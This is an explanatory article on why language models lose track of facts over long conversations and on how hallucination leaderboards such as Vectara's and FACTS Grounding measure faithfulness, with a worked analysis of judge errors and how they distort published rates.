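Suppose Ines is planning a choir concert with a model's help. She writes that the choir has the hall on 14 June and asks for a plan. The model replies with a schedule in which the posters go up two weeks ahead, on 31 May. Later Ines mentions that the hall has moved the choir to 21 June. After several messages about other things, she asks when to put up the posters, and the model answers "31 May" instead of 7 June, which is two weeks before the new date.

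Conversations go wrong in four main ways, and this one could involve any of them:

| Fault | How it could happen in the concert chat |
|---|---|
| The model keeps to an early guess | Ines gave no time, so the model assumed an evening concert. It keeps the 7 pm doors even after she mentions a matinee |
| The model treats its own reply as evidence | It copies "31 May" from its plan instead of counting back from the concert |
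| A correction fails to replace the old fact | It has both dates in front of it and counts back from 14 June |
| The system loses or distorts older turns | A summary of the early messages kept 14 June and dropped the change |

A model would answer "31 May" if it copied the plan, missed the correction or relied on a bad summary, so researchers can't identify the cause from the answer alone. They separate the possible causes by changing one part of the conversation history and checking whether the answer changes.

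To be faithful to a conversation, an answer has to fit what still holds when the model writes it. One of Ines's messages does support 14 June, so a detector that looks for the best-matching sentence, as SummaC does, would pass an answer based on that message even if the date has since changed.

### The same request, whole or in pieces

The best-known experiment on this problem, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), took requests that models could already handle in one message and split them across several. In one maths problem, a boy wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first message of the split version asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will get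 3 hours instead of the correct 5.

The researchers took 600 requests from six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, and split each request into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Each of 15 models handled every request ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Splitting a request into pieces also rewords it, so the researchers tested the effect of rewording separately by putting all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. The models then scored 95.1% of what they had scored on the original wording. When the same pieces came over several turns, they scored about 61% of it on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause the loss.

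Laban and colleagues divided the loss into lower ability and lower consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a request, which is close to its best run. For consistency, they used

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

Suppose a model solves the same nine out of ten problems every time when each problem is given in one message, but its average success rate falls to 60% when each is spread over several messages. The drop could be a loss of ability, where the model now solves six problems every time and never solves the other four. It could also be a loss of consistency, where the model can still solve nine problems but solves each in only six or seven runs out of ten.

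In the experiment, ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split request differed by 50 points on average. The measure is rather coarse, because a pass-or-fail problem that a model solves in six runs out of ten counts as a gap of 100 points. Still, the result means that a second attempt in a new chat has a good chance of going better. Even with the temperature set to zero to remove randomness from the replies, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points on whole requests and 30 on split ones.

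Most of these tasks measure whether the final answer is correct, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness, though an answer that ignores one of the user's requirements does contradict the conversation. The summarising task comes closest to measuring faithfulness. The user supplies about twenty documents, and the model writes a summary with citations. The researchers scored the summaries for coverage and accurate attribution. Spreading the documents over several turns lowered GPT-4.1's score from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 31.2 to 24.9. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. This resembles the "lost in the middle" effect in long documents.

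Spreading the source over several turns doesn't hurt performance on every task. When the user supplied a German text two sentences at a time for translation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they had the whole text at once. Each new sentence added to the translation without changing what came before. Models have trouble when a new detail changes the whole answer, as in the example of the melting snowballs.

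The 15 models are now old, but newer ones show the same weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models on the same six tasks. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok had the highest score on whole requests but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on single messages only imperfectly predicts how it will do in a long chat.

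### Early guesses

Models in these experiments often gave a full answer before they had the full request. In the coding and maths conversations that Laban and colleagues examined, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models did better when their first attempt came after the first fifth. This is only a correlation, and requests that lead to early answers may also be harder in other ways.

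A model's early guesses seem to carry over into its later answers. Correct programs written over a conversation were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from requests given all at once. The researchers think models build on their earlier attempts without removing the assumptions those attempts contained.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the interaction more than the model. They argue that guessing is reasonable because training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and just supplies the next piece of the request, so the model continues as if the user had approved the guess. A real user like Ines would probably correct it by replying that the concert is in the afternoon.

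Their argument treats success as the product of two things:

chance of a right answer ≈ chance of identifying the request × chance of carrying it out

They think a larger model improves only the second. Users leave things out, so even a very capable model has to assume they want what an average user would want.

This is a fair criticism of the simulated user, but the theory doesn't fit the experiment very well. By the last turn, the user has supplied every piece of the request, and models did almost as well as usual when the same pieces came in one message. This suggests that the models have the information but fail to use it. Liu and colleagues also support their claim about size by describing a constant loss of about 60% across models. In the original results, the models kept roughly 60% of their scores, and the share varied from 51% to 66%.

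Their remedy is more convincing than the theory. A second model, the "mediator", reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete instruction, which the first model then carries out. The mediator follows guidelines drawn from pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task. One guideline is to assume that a user who hasn't approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. Liu and colleagues report that this recovered much of the loss in several models, including GPT-5.2. The result is expected given the bulleted-list control, because the model again receives the whole request at once.

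### The model's own replies as evidence

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares the full conversation history with versions that omit or shorten the model's replies, to test whether rereading them helps the model. Li and colleagues summarise the results as showing that these earlier replies can be unnecessary or even harmful. But follow-ups such as "Make it shorter" or "The second one is wrong" can't be understood without the reply they refer to, and the study separates these from requests that stand alone.

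Li and colleagues tested the effect on completed conversations by replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", leaving the user's messages unchanged, and having the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering only about a seventh of what the models had lost through splitting.

The average effect was small, but it combined large gains and large losses. Removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions, but lowered them by 13 points on coding, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful work. DeepSeek's average fell by 15 points. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures (51%) became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) became failures, which raised the success rate from 69% to 75%.

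Removing the replies also makes the prompt shorter, which could help by itself. To check this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations they compared, the gain was 6.8 points with this padding and 6.9 without it, so the content of the replies seems to matter more than their length.

The researchers then took 237 conversations in which splitting had lowered the score and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer. But most individual replacements made no difference, and 11% made the answer worse. Some of the improvements were probably luck, since the researchers started from failures and had several tries at each. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more,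 only 72% came out the same way all three times. In a control with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply gained 8 points over rerunning the rest of the conversation, which suggests the effect is real but smaller.

A reply's position hardly predicted whether removing it would help, so software can't solve the problem by deleting the oldest or newest replies. Li and colleagues describe two kinds of training that can reduce the loss without requiring software to decide which replies to delete. One trains models on cleaned-up histories. The other brings a model's answer in a long chat closer to the better answer it gives when the same request comes in one message.

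### Corrections and forgotten details

The original experiment only added information and never changed it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) added corrections and changes of task. They took problems with known answers and invented an earlier version of each request for the user to revise. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York and then change the location to Brooklyn. The last message always completes the original problem, so a program can check the answer without an LLM judge.

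These are GPT-5.5's scores:

| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the whole request at once | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Adds two details later | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Corrects two details | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Changes the task twice | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| Does all six | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Two corrections lowered GPT-5.5's scores by at most four points, and it did slightly better with them on software fixes, though there were only 50 of those problems. Changing the task lowered its scores much more in maths and database queries. The older GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern when asked to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two corrections and 82% of the time after two changes of task.

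So GPT-5.5 would probably have handled Ines's new date if she had announced it clearly. But the simulated users introduced each change with an explicit phrase and made only one change per message. Real users can make corrections much less obviously, for example by mentioning that the caterer is free on the 21st.

In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) identified six recurring faults from failures in real conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, such as forgetting an early remark, using an outdated value and mistaking what "it" refers to. They then checked 1,875 further conversations and found a substantial problem in 1,354 (72%). Of those, 643 (47%) matched one of the six faults, and most of the rest involved ordinary hallucinations, failed tools, gaps in specialist knowledge or wrong refusals. The 72% does not measure how often chatbots fail in general, because the researchers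 selected conversations that were likely to contain problems. The audit does show that losing track of the conversation is a common kind of failure in real use.

The benchmark has 209 new conversations in Chinese, each 12 to 76 turns long. In one, the user complains early on about cat hair on the couch, and more than 40 turns later asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. A model that does not account for the cat may suggest lilies, which are poisonous to cats. In another, the user raises a price, changes it back and then asks for the final list.

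The first column of scores below is the share of replies that met every requirement. The others give partial credit:

| Model | Everything right | Early remarks | Latest values | Distant references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 71.2% | 84.9% | 69.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39.9% | 48.9% | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 80.2% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 68.0% | 53.8% | 76.6% |
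| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.4% | 52.2% | 74.9% | 67.9% |

The low scores in the first column partly reflect the design of the test. The researchers chose the 209 conversations from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, and a reply may have to pass up to 176 checks. The scores for early remarks also depend on factual knowledge. Grok's reply took the cat into account and excluded lilies, but recommended other flowers that are poisonous to cats.

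Gemini's weakness was giving outdated values. After several price changes, it gave a price that the user had already replaced, apparently because its own earlier replies still contained the old one. Ye and colleagues found that leaving the model's replies out of the history reduced such errors, but keeping them helped models recall early remarks. Repeating a fact in a reply makes it easier for the model to find later, whether or not it is still true.

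### Summaries and stored memories

The whole chat history won't always fit in the prompt, and sending it every time makes each reply slower and more expensive. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues therefore propose condensing the history automatically in the background. Other systems, such as Mem0 and MemoryBank, store facts about the user and retrieve them in later chats.

Any such system has to decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask. A remark about cat hair can look unimportant until the user asks which flowers to buy, since some are poisonous to cats. The system can also miss corrections. If it stores "the concert is on 14 June" and later "the hall moved us to 21 June" as separate facts, a search for the concert date may return only the first. A safer system would mark the old date as replaced and keep the user's own words with it. The clinical notes that Asgari and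 colleagues studied illustrate the risk of storing only short facts.

*LongMemEval* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of long-term memory. Ye and colleagues point out that it spreads the facts over separate sessions, while their test uses one conversation that the user keeps revising.

Repeating what the user wrote avoids the risks of summarising it. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on four of their tasks:

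| Format | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| The same, with every earlier piece repeated each turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| The same, with one full recap at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The recap contains the same pieces as the single message, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it. The main difference is the old conversation above the recap, so having the right information in the latest message doesn't fully cancel the effect of that conversation. The problem persists in newer models. Tack and colleagues found that on database queries with two changes of task, restating the user's current request at every turn raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, but it scored 80% when it had the whole request at once.

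When a long chat goes wrong, Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it and pasting the result into a new chat. This result is also a model-written summary, so the user should check it for outdated dates and missing details before pasting it.

### Checking a conversation turn by turn

A detector for conversations has to decide what counts as the source at each turn. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, built one that works through a conversation in order. For each of the assistant's turns, a language model:

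1. splits the turn into separate claims, using the earlier conversation to work out what words like "it" refer to;
2. checks each claim against the document supplied for that turn and a running list of earlier claims;
3. sorts the claims that fail into contradictions, claims without evidence, opinions and personal statements, and admissions of ignorance;
4. adds the supported claims and the opinions to the running list.

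In one conversation, the assistant mentions that people called Elvis the king of rock and roll. It repeats this several turns later, when the current document is about Michael Jackson. A detector that checks only that document would mark the claim as unsupported, but VISTA finds it in the running list.

Such cases are rare in the available test sets. On FaithDial, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia, removing the running list left DeepSeek's accuracy at 81.7%. With GPT-5 as the model, VISTA still judged 79.5% of turns correctly on FaithDial, compared with 64.7% for an ordinary LLM judge. Much of this advantage seems to come from using the conversation to interpret each claim and from the worked examples in the prompt.

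The running list was a poor way to find contradictions between turns. Lewis and colleagues tested it on 500 conversations, half of which contained a turn that contradicted an earlier one. In one conversation, the assistant mentions a brother who lives out of town and later a brother who lives in the city. As list items, these could be about two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that they are about the same one. When the detector was given the full conversation as well as the list, GPT-5's F1 rose from 24.9% to 86.1%. An assistant that remembers a chat only as a list of facts could miss contradictions for the same reason.

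GPT-5 scored higher still, at 89.1%, as an ordinary judge reading the conversation without splitting anything into claims. But weaker models such as DeepSeek did better with VISTA and the full conversation. On single documents, too, small detectors gained the most from splitting text into claims.

VISTA's standard version would also have trouble with the concert date. It extracts claims only from the assistant's turns, so Ines's correction would enter the running list only if the model repeated it. To check an answer against what a user has said, the detector needs the user's messages too.

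*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on conversations about Korean finance. GPT-4o wrote faithful conversations from real financial documents, and then GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted one fault into each, such as a changed number or a statement that conflicts with an earlier turn. People reviewed and corrected the test set, which has 404 faithful and 404 faulty examples.

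In some questions, the user asks the assistant to reconfirm something from earlier. For example, a customer may want to check that they understood a loan limit. The search results change at every turn, so the evidence may now be only in the conversation. Unlike HaluEval's dialogue test, this test gives the detector the documents as well as the earlier turns.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best detector, with an F1 of 0.860, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.823. All the models had trouble with refusals. When the documents lacked the answer and the assistant correctly said so, the leading commercial models often marked the reply as faulty. Using such a detector to train an assistant could teach it to guess.

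These scores come from faults that the researchers inserted, and the mix of faults in real use is different. Cho and colleagues also examined a financial chatbot already in use. Of 224 confirmed hallucinations, 73 were invented details, 65 were answers to questions that the documents couldn't answer, and only 11 conflicted with earlier turns. In this kind of service, therefore, most faults are of types that also occur with a single question.

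They estimate that 21.9% of the chatbot's replies contained a hallucination, counting irrelevant answers and unnecessary refusals. Without those, the figure would be about 19%. The estimate depends on the 434 flagged replies they inspected closely being typical of all 960.

### Sources the model chooses itself

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also tests conversations, but it does not supply a source text. The model answers questions about law, medicine, research and coding, and must cite a source for its claims except on the coding questions. The benchmark checks whether the model's claims match the sources it cites, so a low score doesn't show that the model would misreport a user's own document.

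Another language model writes the follow-ups to the 950 opening questions. For all but the coding questions, an automatic judge looks up each cited source, reads the relevant parts and marks a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cites a real paper about a set of test questions and describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. When checking whether a source's content supports a claim, the judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, though they labelled only about 120 claims.

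Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, about 30%, compared with about 60% without search. Search helps a model find real sources, but the model still attributes claims to them that they don't contain.

Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations became more common in later turns, which they attribute to early errors carrying over. That is plausible, because a model's own replies can strongly influence its later ones. But later questions may also be narrower and harder to find sources for, since each follow-up builds on the answers before it. Asking the same late question in a new chat would help separate the two explanations.

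## How unfaithful are current models, and how far can the published rates be trusted?

Published rates of unfaithful answers for well-known models range from about 3% to about 70%, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Most quoted figures come from two public leaderboards. Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, counts summaries that depart from an article. FACTS Grounding, which Google developed and Kaggle hosts, counts answers that stay within a supplied document. The leaderboards can show that one model does much worse than another on a particular task, but they don't reliably estimate how often a model will be unfaithful to a company's own documents.

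### How Vectara counts hallucinated summaries

Vectara started its leaderboard in 2023 with 1,000 articles. By late 2025 the best models had similar scores, so the company switched to 7,731 harder articles from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport, some of them 32,000 tokens long. About half are fairly simple, like a first-person piece about panic attacks. The rest are more complex, like an extract from a chip manual explaining how the signals on a row of pins determine how a device starts up.

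To score a model, Vectara follows three steps:

1. It sends the model every article with the same prompt, which asks for a concise summary.
2. Its own detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score from 0 to 1.
3. It counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries below that line.

The model is prompted to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under 20% of the passage's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, it is to reply "I am unable to summarize this text." Vectara excludes these refusals from the hallucination rate and publishes the answer rate (the share of articles each model summarised) alongside it.

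Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro, which is much better at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher on the complex articles and generally higher on the longer ones.

With so many articles, chance adds or subtracts less than one percentage point. HHEM's mistakes matter far more. A rate of 3.3% includes both correct and false alarms, so HHEM can't have wrongly flagged more than 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries. A detector that raises so few false alarms may also miss many real errors. One table, Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, gives a Vectara detector 100% precision but only 26.9% recall. If HHEM performed like that on Vectara's own articles, the true rates would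 be

3.3% / 0.269 = 12% for Flash-Lite and 13.6% / 0.269 = 51% for Gemini 3 Pro

These figures show how far a published rate can be from the true rate when a detector is cautious about flagging errors. They are not estimates of the true rates, because the table doesn't give the detector's version and the detector's recall may be much better on ordinary summaries.

### The gap between reasoning models and simpler ones

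It seems odd that a small model beats models that are better at almost everything else. One possible explanation is that reasoning models have learned to answer even when the source doesn't support an answer, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggested for questions with a missing fact. Another is that they draw more conclusions. If an article reports a strike in March and a fall in sales in April, a reasoning model may write that the strike caused the fall. That claim would be unsupported and would break the instruction not to infer.

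Some of the conclusions may be correct but still be counted as errors, because small detectors are often weak at combining evidence and HHEM might flag a sound inference. A small model that stays close to the article's wording would be less likely to have a correct statement flagged, and less likely to make a real error.

Summary length could also contribute. Suppose 0.5% of claims are unsupported in every model's summaries, and the errors are independent. A summary with 7 claims then has a 3.4% chance of containing an error, and one with 29 claims has a 13.5% chance. Those figures are close to the actual rates for Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro, so length alone could explain the gap only if Gemini 3 Pro made about four times as many claims. That difference seems too large, though the prompt does allow a 1,000-word summary of a 5,000-word article. Vectara publishes each model's average summary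 length, so readers can check how much the lengths differ.

Refusals can explain at most part of the gap. Vectara's top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. Even if Flash-Lite had refused 5% of the articles and would have got them all wrong, counting them as errors would raise its rate from 3.3% to 8.1%, still well below 13.6%.

Results from other tests cast doubt on whether reasoning itself is the cause. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work for Vectara, were dissatisfied with existing detectors and built a second leaderboard on FaithJudge, a method in which the judge sees human notes on other models' answers. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates on that leaderboard of 9.78% for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o and 16.44% for Llama 3.3 70B, which are not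 reasoning models.

A cleaner test would run the same model with reasoning on and off, keep summary length constant, and have people check a sample of the summaries. Until someone does this, Vectara's gap is good evidence that being a strong reasoning model doesn't guarantee faithful summaries, but weak evidence that reasoning makes summaries less faithful.

### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

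FACTS Grounding covers more than summaries. People wrote its 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. In one, which has a document of about 1,100 tokens, the user has seen window-washing robots on social media and asks how they work and what they mean for human window washers. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the prompts mostly test whether a model can report what the document says.

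Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept these prompts for version 2 but changed the judges from Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. As before, one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, and a second check fails any answer that doesn't deal with the request. The final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

These were some of the scores in December 2025, with 95% confidence intervals:

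| Model | Answers passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% ± 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% ± 3.0 |

The second, third and fourth models score too close together to rank. (The wider margins of error for Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini are about what you would get from using half the prompts, so their scores may come from only the public or only the private half.) Reasoning models are at both ends of the table, and GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, is in between.

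News coverage often quotes the FACTS Score, which averages grounding with three other tests: questions about images, recall of facts from training, and web search. Gemini 3 Pro was fourth on grounding but came first on the average because it did so well on recall and search. OpenAI's o3 came fifth overall and second to last on grounding. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts should use the grounding score rather than the average.

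### What judge errors do to a score

The confidence intervals allow for the limited number of prompts but not for mistakes by the judges. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers that people had labelled. Their percentages imply that 252 of the answers were grounded and 68 were not, and that the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Grounded answers passed | Ungrounded answers passed |
|---|---|---|
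| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 22 of 68 (32%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |

So GPT-5 wrongly failed more than a quarter of the good answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed half of the bad ones. If a share *g* of a model's answers is truly grounded, its expected score from a judge is

score = *g* × share of grounded answers passed + (1 − *g*) × share of ungrounded answers passed

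For a model that is grounded 80% of the time, the GPT-5 judge would give 0.8 × 72.6% + 0.2 × 32.4%, or about 65%. Here are the results for other models, before any answers fail for not dealing with the request:

| Truly grounded | GPT-5's score | Gemini 2.5 Flash's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | 51% | 42% |
| 50% | 52% | 67% | 60% |
| 80% | 65% | 77% | 71% |
| 90% | 69% | 80% | 74% |
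| 100% | 73% | 83% | 78% |

Because the judges make mistakes, a model with no grounded answers would score 42%, and one with only grounded answers would score 78%. Improving from 80% to 90% grounded halves the number of unfaithful answers but raises the score by less than four points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% would correspond to a true rate of about 90%, so a reader who concluded from the score that a quarter of its answers are unfaithful could be badly wrong.

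This conversion doesn't work for models further down the table. A model that was never grounded should still score about 42%, yet o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. GPT-5.1's score of 50% would mean that only 22% of its answers were grounded, which is hard to believe for documents averaging 2,500 tokens.

Answers that failed to address the request could lower the scores, but there would have to be many of them. If o3's answers were really grounded 60% of the time, the judges would be expected to pass 64% of them as grounded. About 43% of those would then have to fail the second check, on whether they address the request, to bring the score down to 36%. In version 1, that check lowered scores by only 1% to 5%.

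More probably, the judges make different mistakes on different models. An answer with more claims gives a judge more chances to wrongly flag a supported one. If a judge had an independent 1.5% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, it would pass 74% of fully grounded answers with 20 claims, but only 40% of those with 60. A model that writes long, dense answers would then score badly even if all its claims were supported. Some models' errors may also be easier for the judges to detect.

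The judges' error rates are also uncertain, because they rest on only 68 ungrounded answers. GPT-5 passed 32% of these, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 43%.

Applying the same correction to version 1 gives more believable results. Jacovi and colleagues published each judge's error rates and each judge's scores for nine models, so one can estimate the true rate separately from each judge and see whether the estimates agree:

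| Model | From Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts | From GPT-4o's verdicts | From Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 81% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 82% | 76% |
| o1-preview | 34% | 38% | 46% |

They agree fairly well, given that each judge's errors were measured on only about 60 ungrounded answers. The correction also widens the gaps between models. GPT-4o's lead over o1-preview grows from 18 points to about 40. Lenient or careless judging therefore probably doesn't fully explain the low scores of OpenAI's early reasoning models, although all three judges might share a bias against the way those models write.

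### How the judge's prompt changes the result

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the same 320 answers with the old prompt and with a slightly modified one. It passed 283 (88%) with the old prompt and 205 (64%) with the new one, while people had passed 252 (79%). With the new prompt, GPT-5 caught 46 of the ungrounded answers instead of 19, but it also failed 51 more of the answers that people had passed.

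With the new prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 245 answers, while humans passed 252. The totals are close because Gemini wrongly failed 42 answers and wrongly passed 35, and these mistakes nearly cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel out if Gemini were grading answers from a better or worse model.

Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of company-reported scores, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% in version 2. The preview was a slightly different model, but stricter judging is the more likely reason for most of the 14-point drop, since the prompts were the same.

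### Why the rankings disagree

GPT-5 was among the best models on FACTS Grounding and had a rate above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard, outside the leading group. Both results can be right, because the tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an article | Answer questions, summarise or rewrite |
| Length of source | Up to 32,000 tokens | Average 2,500 tokens, up to 32,000 |
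| Instructions | One prompt, with a limit on length | A different request for each document |
| Detector | HHEM, with a cut-off of 0.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, averaged |
| Small error in a long answer | May leave the score above 0.5 | Should fail the answer |
| Refusals | Left out of the rate | Fail if they don't deal with the request |

How refusals are counted can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose one model refuses 100 of 1,000 articles and gets 36 of the other 900 wrong, while a second summarises all 1,000 and gets 80 wrong. Vectara's method excludes refusals, so the first model has the lower rate, 4% against 8%. If refusals count as failures, the second model has the lower rate, 8% against 13.6%. Which method is better depends on the use. A hospital might prefer a system that sometimes declines, while someone summarising customer reviews would probably find refusals more annoying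 than an occasional error.

Strictness affects the size of the rates even where two tests roughly agree on the order. These three models appear in both the FaithJudge and FACTS results:

| Model | Hallucination rate, FaithJudge | Answers failed, FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.26% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.94% | 54.4% |

GPT-4.1 does much worse than the two Gemini models on both tests, but its implied rate of unfaithful answers is about one in eight in the first column and more than one in two in the second. Part of the difference comes from the FACTS judges failing good answers, and part from the check on whether an answer deals with the request.

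Neither leaderboard tests the conditions that cause some of the worst failures. Both stop at 32,000 tokens, but fabrication rose most at much greater lengths in Roig's tests, and neither spreads the source over multiple turns of a conversation.

### Who runs the tests

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. Its launch announcement ends by recommending HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations, and high hallucination rates are good advertising for both. That doesn't make the rates wrong, and HHEM may well underestimate them. The bigger problem is that the articles are private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking HHEM's output on a sample of the summaries.

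Google's position is different because it ranks its own models against its competitors'. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article for journalists, points out that Google created the benchmark and that its model tops the leaderboard. As a precaution, Kaggle keeps half of the prompts private and tests the models itself (Google DeepMind, 2025), though Google owns Kaggle. The other half are public, so anyone can repeat that part of the test with different judges.

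The judges may also favour their own answers. In version 1, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers, which was a reason to use judges from three companies. Version 2 has judges from only Google and OpenAI, and those companies' models have the four highest scores. If one of two judges favoured a model by about three points, the model's average would rise by only about 1.6, much less than the gap of almost eight points between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. But that could easily change the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which are 0.3 points apart and both judge their own answers. OpenAI's models also have the two lowest scores, so having a judge from the same company doesn't guarantee a high score.

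### Applying these figures to newer models

The launch scores are about a year old, and companies have since released much stronger models. According to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.17% by March 2026. If the judges made the same mistakes on GPT-5.2's answers as on the test answers, that score would mean about 95% of its answers were grounded.

It is also close to the 78% that a perfectly faithful model would be expected to score. Cheng and colleagues write that a top FACTS Score of 69% leaves "considerable headroom", but that score is an average across all four tests. On grounding, much of the remaining gap to 100% may be good answers that the judges wrongly fail. The leaderboard will need more accurate judges before it can separate the best models of late 2026.

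New models are not always more faithful than the ones before them. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding but 13 points higher on recalling facts. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5 on grounding. Some of these drops could come from running the models with different amounts of reasoning. Before switching to a new model, a company should look up that exact version on the current leaderboards, then run both the old and new versions on a sample of its own documents.
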